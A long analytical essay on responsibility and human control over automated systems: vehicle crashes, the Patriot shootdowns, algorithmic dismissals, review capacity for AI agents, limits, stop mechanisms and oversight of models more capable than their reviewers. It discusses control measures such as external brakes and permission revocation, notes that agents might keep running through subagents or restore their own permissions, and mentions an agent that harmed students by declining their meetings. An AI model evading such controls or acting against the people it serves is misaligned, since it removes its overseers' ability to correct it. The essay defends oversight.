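On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. Within days, as Elish recounts, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the operator might face charges.

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency when it could no longer avoid a crash, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television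 show, and looked up about one second before the impact. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her less hard.

So the operator had some ability to prevent the death, and she broke a clear company rule against using a phone. But Uber controlled far more. Its software switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. In Volvo's later simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the operators in each car from two to one, according to Streetsblog USA. Uber told the NTSB that managers spot-checked videos of its operators, but it could not document how often.

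The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of safeguards against complacency, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk.

In March 2019 a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Wamsley, 2019, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*), but in 2020 a grand jury charged its employee, the car's operator, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no jury compared its conduct with the operator's.

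The operator was only partly a crumple zone, because she could have seen Herzberg and her job was to look. But she had no say over the brakes or who sat beside her, so under the test she can bear some of the blame but not all of it.

### The verdict against Tesla

A jury did divide the blame for another crash. In April 2019, the driver of a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone while using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that he had to supervise. He bent down to look for it, went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

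In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It ordered the company to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The driver had already settled with the victims. This was the first federal jury verdict on such a crash.

According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written in support of Tesla, the plaintiffs argued that the car was defective in three ways: Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to suitable roads, had not used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and had not made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

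The brief replies that the driver was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Florida law judges a product by the technology available when the manufacturer made it. Braking for objects outside the lane might also have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there and risk being hit from behind.

These are good points about braking, since a car that ignored its driver's pedal input would have weakened his ability to override the system. They are less persuasive about where Autopilot could be used, because only Tesla could decide which roads to offer it on. It is harder to say whether a restriction would have prevented this crash, because the driver might have reached for his phone anyway.

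In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla's appeal, argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, partly because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But the driver's larger share of the blame does not rule out that Tesla's conduct was bad enough to punish, so a court has to judge that conduct separately.

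The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still listed the appeal as pending in August. A bill to limit manufacturers' liability for such systems died in a Florida Senate committee in March, but its sponsor can refile it, according to Electrek, an electric vehicle news site.

Much of the contrast with Tempe comes from procedure. A criminal court has to convict or acquit each defendant, and prosecutors rarely find it easy to prove a crime by a whole company. A civil jury can divide responsibility by percentages, which suits a system that several people partly control. But it does so only if a victim can afford to sue and refuses to settle.

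### Britain's transfer of liability

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles much of this division in advance. Once it is fully in force, a user-in-charge will commit no offence through the way an authorised car drives itself, so the police cannot prosecute her if it runs a red light. But she loses this immunity if she ignores a transition demand beyond the time allowed.

Responsibility for the driving passes to the "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which must ensure that the car continues to drive safely and legally. Regulators can fine the company, order it to correct a fault or withdraw the car's authorisation, but it will not be convicted of careless driving in the driver's place. The company commits a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds information it should have given them, and the penalties are heavier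 if this leads to a death or serious injury.

Compensation is handled separately, under a 2018 Act. If a car injures someone while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured cyclist therefore doesn't have to prove that the software was defective, which would be very hard without the company's data.

This arrangement fits the test well for a passenger who is allowed to read, since she isn't controlling the car. If the car gave her too little time to understand the road at handover, she would become liable again before she had real control, so regulators have to check that the handover period is long enough. The immunity would not have helped either driver in the American cases, because both had to watch the road continuously and the Act protects only the users of cars that can drive themselves safely without such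 monitoring.

### Unlawful dismissals

An employer is liable for an unlawful dismissal whether a manager or a program chose whom to dismiss. The employer is a party to the contract that the dismissal ends, so it cannot defend itself by saying that the software made the decision. National employment law determines whether the worker gets her job back or only money.

She also has a separate claim for compensation if the employer broke the GDPR, for example by letting software dismiss her without meaningful human involvement. She must show that she suffered damage, which can include distress as well as lost pay. The employer escapes liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. A regulator's fine goes to the state, so even if Uber loses its appeal against the Dutch fine, the drivers will have to seek compensation separately.

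The company that supplied the software is harder to hold liable. If it processes data on the employer's behalf, it is liable under the GDPR only when it disobeys the employer's instructions or breaks the duties that apply to processors. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software, but a worker who has lost only wages cannot claim under them. American law may go further on discrimination. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, a software company, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers that used its screening tools.

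The individual reviewer rarely has to pay the worker, but she can still become a crumple zone inside the company. An employer that loses in court may discipline her for careless approvals even though it gave her far more cases than she could examine. Under the test, most of the blame belongs to the manager who set that workload.

A worker needs information from the employer to prove her case. She can request her personal data and an explanation under the GDPR, as the drivers did in the Amsterdam cases against Uber and Ola. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can also learn when and why staff consulted their data, but can learn the employees' names only if they need them to exercise their rights effectively.

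That ruling could be very useful to a suspended courier. If the platform's records show that nobody opened her file until two days after the suspension, the platform can't credibly claim that a human made the decision.

### What the records show

The three fields keep different records, and in each of them the organisation under suspicion often holds the evidence.

| Field | Typical records | Who usually holds them | What they leave uncertain |
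|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Orders, limits on the mission, sensor data and test results | The armed forces | What the commander understood about the weapon |
| Driving | When the system was on, transition demands, overrides, speed and braking | The carmaker or the car's owner | Whether the driver was paying attention |
| Work | Scores, access to files, decisions and written reasons | The employer and its software supplier | Whether the reviewer considered the evidence |

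Cars have the most exact rules. An event data recorder, which the EU requires in new cars, stores speed, braking and similar data for a few seconds around a crash. This data shows how the car moved, but not necessarily whether the person or the system was driving. Regulation 157 therefore requires level 3 cars to record each time the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre, and each time the driver overrides the system. German law requires owners to keep records of changes of control for six months, or three years if there was an accident.

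Weapons have no comparable international standard. The Pentagon's AI principles call for auditable methods and documentation, but these mostly concern how engineers develop a system. An exploding munition also destroys any data it has not already transmitted. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Commanders would specify beforehand what an autonomous system may do, and investigators could compare its behaviour with what the commander had authorised. This would help them determine whether the weapon exceeded its limits or the commander set bad ones.

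The AI Act will require high-risk systems to produce logs, which employers must keep for at least six months. But a log of the software's output will not necessarily show what the reviewer did with it.

Good records can disprove a witness's account. The Tempe operator told investigators she had been using the tablet that displayed the car's status. The tablet's log showed no interaction near the time of the crash, and the streaming company's records showed that her account had been playing a programme throughout the journey. After the Vincennes disaster, the ship's data tapes showed that the airliner had been climbing, although crew members had reported that it was descending towards them. The tapes showed what the system had displayed, but they could not explain why frightened crew members had misread the display.

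An accurate log can also be misleading. In Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* (2026), investigators found that a driver who hit a house in Texas had pressed the accelerator all the way down, overriding Autopilot. The pedal data shows who was controlling the speed, but not whether he meant to accelerate or mistook the pedal for the brake. In 2022, NHTSA examined 16 Tesla crashes and found that Autopilot had, on average, stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact. A log of those crashes might show the human in control at impact, although nobody could have done anything in so little time.

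Records of a reviewer's work are better evidence that she did not consider a case than that she did. If she approved a suspension four seconds after opening a ten-page file, she can't have read it. If the file stayed open for 20 minutes, she may have studied it or been away from her desk. Written reasons are better evidence that she considered the case, especially if they mention a fact the software did not supply, such as the blocked phone signal in a courtyard. But software can also draft reasons, and a reviewer can sign them unread. A court may learn more by questioning her about the case and comparing her reasons with those she gave for other couriers. If 300 decisions contain the same paragraph, she probably didn't think about most of them.

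## What control is left when the machine acts faster than a person can?

If blame should match a person's ability to control what happened, it matters how much time she had. She can prevent a machine's mistake only if she notices the problem, grasps what it is, decides what to do and acts before the harm happens. As a formula, intervention works only if

time to notice + time to grasp + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

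The time needed to act includes the machine's own response time, because a car needs distance to stop after its driver brakes. Researchers on automated driving call the time available to act the "time budget". Faster machines shrink it, and people can only partly keep up. Devitt points out that training can speed up the practised responses of soldiers and pilots, but can't speed up careful deliberation in the same way.

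A level 3 car must normally give its driver ten seconds to take over. At 130 km/h it travels 361 metres in that time, and the driver needs much of those ten seconds to look up and make sense of the road. A missile defence crew may have about a minute. Pressing the button takes almost none of it, but the crew also have to find out whether the computer has identified the object on the screen correctly.

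A payroll decision allows much more time. If software decides on Monday to dock a worker's pay for missed hours and the money goes out on Friday, a manager can easily spend 20 minutes checking the time sheets. But if the software docks the pay of 1,000 workers that week, checking every case takes 333 hours, a week's work for about nine managers. People can therefore run out of time because a single event is too fast or because there are too many slow ones to check.

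### How quickly drivers take over

The most detailed evidence on how long people need to take over comes from driving. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Each study measured how long drivers took to brake, steer or press a button after an automated car signalled them to take over or met a critical event. The mean of the studies' 520 average times, which covered different groups and conditions, was 2.72 seconds.

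That is well within ten seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest drivers had received a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues therefore want future research to separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. In experiments that compared a short time budget with a long one, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time.

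Other conditions mattered about as much. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to the takeover time. Drivers who had already taken over once in an experiment were a second faster the next time, which suggests that a driver who gets her first request in months will be slower than many published averages. Drivers took over 1.41 seconds faster when warnings sounded or vibrated than when they were purely visual, although this result comes from only a few studies.

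Individual drivers differed from one another more than these averages do. Two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang (2020), note in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that some participants may have taken much longer than the mean, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. Conditions that raised the mean also tended to increase the spread between drivers.

The spread matters because a system that is safe for the average driver can still be dangerous for many others. Suppose a level 2 car travelling at 130 km/h fails to react to a stationary lorry 200 metres ahead, and the driver can brake at 8 metres per second squared. If she starts braking after 2.72 seconds, she stops about 20 metres short of the lorry. If she needs 4 seconds, she hits it at about 73 km/h.

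The studies also measured when drivers intervened, not how well they drove afterwards. A driver who swerves after two seconds without checking the next lane counts as fast. Zhang and colleagues summarise an earlier review of eleven studies, which found that drivers given more time took over more slowly but better, and that less than 7 seconds was not enough for a fully distracted driver. Another review, of 17 studies, found that 10 seconds was adequate, but that the driver's state and the situation affect the result. These findings support 10 seconds as a reasonable minimum, but they don't prove that a particular driver has regained control by then. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulators, where a slow response injures nobody, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

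### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

Britain's Ministry of Defence inquiry into the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly did not respond, probably because it had lost power. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their instructors had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them more about generic threats than about recognising false alarms.

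The inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew couldn't know that, and if the object had been a missile aimed at their radar, waiting might have killed them.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in the war and that units had not shared a common picture of the sky. It also criticised Patriot's highly automatic operation and the training of crews to trust the system, which suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the computer had mistaken just one friendly sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would have produced about eight false alarms, nearly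 as many as the real missiles.

The board recommended more involvement and control by operators. That is sensible where the crew have other information to consult, but they can consult little in a minute. The more promising remedies had to be applied before the alarm. Engineers could have narrowed the computer's criteria, which the British inquiry found too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. Commanders could have waited for the battery's communications equipment to arrive before putting it into action, so that the crew could more easily ask other units about the aircraft.

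### When agents outrun their reviewers

An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as editing files or making payments by itself, may take many actions in the time a person needs to check one. The number of people needed to keep up is

reviewers = agents × actions per minute × share of actions reviewed × minutes per review

The figures below are invented for illustration. They assume that each review takes half a minute and that reviewers never take a break.

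| Agents | Actions per minute, each | Share reviewed | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | All | 10 |
| 50 | 20 | All | 500 |
| 50 | 20 | 2% | 10 |
| 50 | 80 | 2% | 40 |
| 200 | 80 | 2% | 160 |
| 200 | 80 | 1 in 800 | 10 |

A company with ten reviewers can check everything that one slow agent does. When it has 200 faster agents, the same ten people can check only one action in 800. Hiring cannot solve this for long, because copying an agent or speeding it up costs far less than training another reviewer.

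A small shortage of staff also causes a growing delay. Ten reviewers who each check 120 actions an hour can handle 1,200. If 1,260 arrive each hour, the queue grows by 60 an hour and reaches 480 after an eight-hour day. If the agents wait for approval, work slows down and managers will want faster reviews. Otherwise, the reviewers are checking actions that have already happened.

Whoever or whatever chooses the one action in 800 for human review therefore has much of the control. A fixed rule, such as sending every payment above £500 to a person, is easy to inspect, but it misses fraud made up of £499 payments. Another AI could look for suspicious patterns, but the human would then see only what it flagged. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the actions the filter let through, since otherwise nobody will learn what it misses.

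### How much harm happens before a stop

If people cannot check each action, they may still be able to stop the agent once something goes wrong. The harm done by then has an upper limit:

harm before the stop ≤ maximum harm per minute × minutes until the stop

Suppose an agent pays refunds of up to £50 and makes 20 payments a minute. At worst, it wastes £1,000 a minute. If staff need 15 minutes to notice a fault, 4 to understand it and 1 to stop the agent, the company can lose up to £20,000. If the agent becomes four times faster but staff take just as long, the possible loss rises to £80,000.

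In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the correct software from seven servers, which made the problem worse. They were able to intervene throughout, but they noticed the problem too late and then misunderstood it.

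The formula works only if stopping the machine also stops the harm. A false message can keep spreading after the agent that sent it is stopped, and a launched munition keeps flying. The formula also needs a realistic maximum rate of harm. An agent that can delete a hospital's records might do no harm for months and then cause a disaster in one second, so an average rate would be badly misleading.

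### Limits on area, time, number and type

People who cannot intervene while a machine is operating can restrict beforehand what it is able to do. Weapons rules already rely heavily on such limits, and a company could set similar ones for its refund agent. The agent could be limited to one shop's accounts, lose its permission at six o'clock, spend at most £5,000 a day, and send money only to the card the customer paid with.

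The spending limit stops the agent from paying out more than £5,000 in a day, however fast it works and however slowly staff react. This is the main reason limits set beforehand can still work at speeds where live supervision does not.

A limit on duration is weaker in this respect because it would have to shrink each time the machine became faster, while a limit on the number of actions would not. Permission to act for an hour allows 1,200 actions at 20 a minute, but 4,800 at 80 a minute. This strengthens Norway's case for restoring the cap on engagements to the UN text on autonomous weapons.

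But a limit on the number of actions treats them all alike, and one deletion can do more harm than 1,000 refunds. Limits on the type of action deal with this by ruling out the dangerous ones, but harmless actions can still combine into harmful ones. An agent may have good reasons to read a customer list and to send emails, but together these permissions let it send the list to a stranger.

Limits also need something to enforce them. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that took on the unwanted trades, but it had not connected the limit to any automatic control on its orders, so a person had to watch it. If the bank refuses any payment that would exceed £5,000, the limit holds even when the agent is faulty, whereas a limit written only in the agent's instructions depends on the agent following them.

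### Pauses, automatic stops and delayed effect

A machine can also do most of its work at full speed and wait for a person's decision before any irreversible step. The person can then take as much time as she needs, and limiting the wait to those steps keeps the number of reviews low. If 50 agents take 20 actions a minute each and one action in 2,000 is irreversible, she has a decision to make every two minutes on average. One person could handle that for a while, though she would need relief and some way to deal with several requests at once.

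The American weapons directive includes a pause of this kind. A weapon that cannot keep to its limits must end the engagement or ask its operator for further input. Firlej and Taeihagh see this as a point where a policy built mainly on design returns to direct control. Pauses work badly where waiting is dangerous, as in air defence. They also depend on somebody having correctly listed the irreversible steps. Such a list would obviously include deleting a backup, but it might omit sending a routine email, which is also irreversible because the recipient cannot be made to forget what it revealed.

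Automatic stop rules save even more time, because people decide beforehand what counts as trouble. American stock exchanges, for instance, halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close. The refund agent could stop if it paid the same customer three times in an hour. Staff could then investigate without losing more money.

A stop rule can fail when its measurements are wrong. Devitt describes a sensor that reports 95% confidence that it has detected an enemy truck, but the enemy has put out cardboard cut-outs of wheels. A rule that stops the system when its confidence falls below 90% would not stop it here. Rules that count payments or complaints are safer than rules that rely on the machine's estimate of its own accuracy. But they will also produce false alarms, and a company that loses money each time its agent stops will be tempted to raise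 the threshold.

When a decision can wait, an employer can announce it first and let people object. In the payroll example, the software would tell all 1,000 workers on Monday that it planned to dock their pay. If 5% objected, managers would have 50 cases to check, which would take about 17 hours instead of 333. The workers themselves would look for mistakes, and they know better than anyone whether they were at work.

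This would miss workers who do not read the message or are afraid to complain, and few people will report an error in their favour. It would also fail in urgent cases, such as when a driver is accused of threatening passengers. The employer could suspend him at once but keep paying him until a full review.

### Advance control directives

Devitt's advance control directive is a more detailed way of deciding beforehand, modelled on the instructions patients give for their future care. It is part of what Devitt calls "meaningful human command", under which a commander can be responsible for a system without constantly directing it.

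The directive is meant for systems that act when humans cannot intervene. Some are too fast, such as software that responds to a cyberattack. Others are too slow to hold anyone's attention, such as an uncrewed submarine that spends weeks crossing empty ocean. A swarm may have too many members for one person to follow. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners.

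Before deployment, the commander would work with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators in a simulator. They would slow down a fast system so that she could examine each decision, and speed up a slow one so that weeks of sailing became something she could follow. The resulting document would specify:

- what the system can do and where it is vulnerable;
- the conditions and types of mission for which the commander authorises it;
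- her goals and the risks she accepts;
- which behaviour the manufacturer answers for and which she does;
- what the system must record for a later review.

This is better than a bare limit on area or time because it makes the commander think through particular situations. In Devitt's view, how well that is done also affects the commander's responsibility. A commander who signs after being given incomplete or misleading information has not made a free decision, just as a patient cannot properly consent to a treatment that doctors have misdescribed.

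The medical comparison also raises an objection. Devitt acknowledges a large body of evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and in ways nobody discussed. War is at least as unpredictable. She answers that people can limit an autonomous system to functions they can plan for, and that the system cannot change its mind about what they agreed. The second point is weaker. It holds for a system that follows fixed rules, but one that learns or interprets its instructions may depart from what the commander meant even if nobody rewrites the document.

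### Can a limit foresee the context?

The conflict between Devitt's argument and the medical evidence is one case of a more general dispute about preset limits. Critics of such limits can say that the right action often depends on facts that nobody knew when the limits were set. Devitt asks what an autonomous naval vessel should do if it comes across a stranded boat full of people and helping them could reveal the vessel's position. If its directive covered only attacks, the vessel would sail past, and the commander might be to blame for that omission.

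Defenders can reply that people should narrow the limits until the context is predictable. Suppose civilians have a 1% chance of entering a munition's target area in any ten minutes. Cutting the window from two hours to ten minutes would lower the chance that they arrive from about 11% to 1%. The commander could also shorten the window further or choose an area of sea that almost nobody enters.

This reply is sound, but the example only partly shows how narrow limits bring back the demand for human attention that they were supposed to reduce. To cover the same two hours, the commander needs twelve ten-minute windows and must check the area before each one. If she renews the permission without checking, the risk over the two hours is still about 11%. An army with 500 such munitions would have to find many more people to authorise them or use the munitions less.

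Some contexts also cannot be narrowed by setting a smaller area or a shorter time window. The agent that declined meetings for a research-group leader broke no limit with any single refusal, and the harm to her students appeared only over a week. The agent's owner could add a rule about students, but only after realising that she needed one. For agents that deal with people, it is fairly easy to write limits on what they can spend, delete or publish, but much harder to write limits on treating people badly, so somebody still has to check the results.

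The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much people lose by refusing a task. If they can restrict a system to cases they understand and leave the rest undone, preset limits can give them real control. But if competition or an enemy's attack pushes them to use it outside those cases, they will either loosen the limits or be hindered by them.

### Stopping a model mid-task

Even with good limits, people will want to be able to stop an AI model that behaves unexpectedly. A stop command gives them a veto, but it may work only if the system complies. A driver's brake pedal acts on the wheels regardless of what the software does, whereas a message telling an agent to stop has to pass through the same model that may be malfunctioning.

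Microsoft tried to address compliance directly in a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page document published in September 2026 and meant to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models in an interview (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The draft puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing the task (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

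That order of priorities matters because an agent told to finish a job could otherwise treat the stop command as an obstacle. But writing a code does not ensure that a model will follow it. When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it in training, and it intends a revised version to guide its models from 2027. It would still have to show that the training had worked in situations it had not tested.

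A month later Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued for a control that does not rely on the model. He wants an "emergency brake" that always lets an authorised person pause or shut down a model mid-task, according to *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026). He argues that companies should treat advanced models like powerful employees, who may make mistakes or fall under an attacker's influence. Companies should therefore limit what a model can access, log what it does and keep these controls outside the model.

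His reason is that nobody can trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights, the numbers that training sets inside it. A company that uses a model cannot verify that the model will always comply, so it should not simply rely on the maker's assurances. Bloomberg's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026) also reports this point. Microsoft sells software for managing AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but the argument is right. If the bank can cancel the refund agent's access to the account, the payments stop whatever the agent does. The code and the brake are also compatible, since people have less reason to fear that a model trained to accept shutdown will try to bypass the brake.

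The brake shortens only the last part of the time budget. In the refund example, stopping the agent took 1 of the 20 minutes, so an instant brake would reduce the possible loss from £20,000 to £19,000. An alarm that cut the time to notice from 15 minutes to 2 would reduce it to £7,000. Nadella's other principles help more with noticing, especially his demands that every meaningful action leave a tamper-proof record that people can read, and that no model check its own work.

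Stopping in the middle of a task can also do damage. If an agent is moving a company's payroll to a new system and has deleted the old records before finishing the new ones, an immediate stop could leave employees unpaid. Engineers can avoid this by having the agent keep the old records until a person has checked the new ones. Similarly, a level 3 car that has to stop brakes gradually with its hazard lights on instead of cutting the engine in the fast lane. For each task, somebody has to decide beforehand what a safe stop is.

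The person who can stop the agent must also be able to stop everything it has started. It may have scheduled a payment for midnight or handed part of its work to other agents, and these can continue after the original has stopped. Revoking the access they all share would stop most of them, provided none could create new accounts or restore its own permissions.

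## What control is left when the machine understands more than its overseers?

An overseer with all the time she needs still has little control if she can't tell whether the machine is right. Rules on human control often ask her to "understand" the system, but that can mean knowing any of three things:

- its limits, meaning the conditions in which it works and how often it fails;
- its reasons for one particular decision;
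- whether the result of that decision is right.

A person can know one of these without the others. A driver may know that her car misreads temporary lane markings without knowing why. A recruiter may read a full account of how software scored an applicant and still not know whether the applicant would be good at the job.

Military rules and driving rules for levels 3 and 4 rely mainly on knowledge of the machine's limits. At those driving levels, engineers and officials hold most of that knowledge. A level 2 driver must mainly judge results, for example by noticing that the car is heading for a barrier. Labour law relies on both reasons and results, since a reviewer must know what a fraud score means and then decide whether a courier stole the food.

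As machines improve, people first lose the ability to judge their results. Unless an answer is easier to check than to find, judging it takes roughly as much skill as producing it. People next lose the ability to judge a machine's reasons, since it can write an explanation that its overseer cannot follow or has no grounds to believe. They can keep track of a machine's limits for longest, because testers can count its failures without understanding its decisions, as long as somebody knows the right answers.

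### Errors in the answer key

Theoretical physicists already face this problem. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists. Without AI, a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring fields would need considerably longer. Each answer was easy to check against a key but hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and code execution, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3 each.

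Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle mistakes in the specialists' solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in each case. A physicist with a veto who trusted the specialists' original solutions would have replaced right answers with wrong ones.

The specialists recognised their mistakes once someone made them look again, so they could still follow the physics. But they looked again only because the researchers had reason to doubt the answer key. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), an expert audit of six other physics tests, found that faults in the tests accounted for 63% of the error cases it examined. People use tests like these to find a model's limits, so once testers can no longer judge the results reliably, they start to misjudge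 those limits too.

Better models also make mistakes that are harder to see. Some errors by the weaker models in Chandra and colleagues' study would have been obvious to an expert, such as applying five-dimensional formulas to a four-dimensional problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which solved 46 problems, made subtler ones, such as a wrong conclusion about how fast an infinite series converges. Someone reviewing a better model's work therefore has fewer errors to find but is less likely to spot each one.

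Software shows the same trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks from METR, an AI evaluation organisation. The best public models now succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. Checking a 27-hour task by redoing it would take a skilled person more than three working days.

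People keep their advantage longer where success is a matter of judgement. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, too. Human opinion partly defines a good answer in tasks like these, so a machine cannot easily prove its overseer wrong.

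### When a veto does more harm than good

An overseer who can't judge results reliably may make things worse by using her veto. Suppose that a system produces 10,000 outputs and 2% are wrong, which gives 200 wrong outputs and 9,800 right ones. Rejecting a wrong output fixes it, and rejecting a right one spoils it. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the reviewer does net good only if

share of wrong outputs she rejects × 200 > share of right outputs she rejects × 9,800

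With 9,800 right outputs and 200 wrong ones, a reviewer must be more than 49 times as likely to reject a wrong output as a right one to fix more outputs than she spoils. Even if she caught every error, she could reject only about 2% of the right outputs before she spoiled as many as she fixed. A reviewer who rejects 60% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones fixes 120 and spoils 490, even though those rates sound competent.

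The West Point cadets in the aircraft experiment resisted about 92% of the wrong advice in the easier rounds. At that rate, with a system that was wrong 2% of the time, they would have prevented more errors than they caused only if they rejected fewer than 1.9% of its right recommendations.

The result changes if a missed error costs much more than a false alarm. In general, the reviewer does net good if

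share of wrong outputs rejected ÷ share of right outputs rejected > (right outputs ÷ wrong outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed error)

The table gives the ratio she has to exceed.

| Outputs that are wrong | Equal costs | A missed error costs 10 times as much | A missed error costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 2% | 49 | 4.9 | 0.49 |
| 0.2% | 499 | 50 | 5 |
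| 0.02% | 4,999 | 500 | 50 |

The reviewer in the example has a ratio of 12. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, she is worthwhile when the system's error rate is 2%. But if engineers cut that rate to 0.2%, she does net harm, although she is no worse at her job. If the ratio a reviewer needs to be worthwhile is below 1, even rejecting outputs at random would do more good than harm. It would then be better to reject everything, which means not using the system for that task.

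The calculation assumes that rejecting a wrong output always fixes it. A reviewer who understands less than the machine may replace one wrong answer with another. If she fixes only half of the errors she rejects, every value in the table doubles.

Weighing one kind of error against another is partly a moral judgement. A platform might consider it equally bad to suspend an honest courier and to keep a dishonest one, but an honest courier would probably consider the suspension worse. Where the law is meant to make a human answerable for a dismissal, however accurate the software is, a human veto may serve that purpose even if it lowers accuracy.

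Organisations can also reduce the harm from false alarms. If a reviewer's rejection triggers a second review instead of replacing the machine's output, a false alarm causes only a few minutes' delay, and a reviewer with mediocre judgement can still be useful. This works for payroll or hiring, but less well for an air-defence crew, who may be killed during the delay.

### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, people can now confirm that a machine's result is right without following how the machine reached it. Proofs in the computer language Lean are written in steps so small that a simple program can check each one. If the program accepts every step, the theorem holds, however long or strange the proof is.

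In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Human mathematicians had settled only the two-dimensional case. The proof arrived on 18 October and the Lean version the next day, according to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). In the same release, OpenAI published a Lean-checked disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long any method must take to solve certain logic problems. Most specialists had believed the hypothesis, and hundreds of papers had assumed it. A reviewer who judged the disproof by its plausibility might well have rejected it, but the Lean check does not depend on what anyone expects.

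The remaining human task is to check that the computer has proved the right theorem, which is much less work than checking the proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page paper on a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. The formal statement of the result takes nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function, so there is little room for it to mean something other than what was intended.

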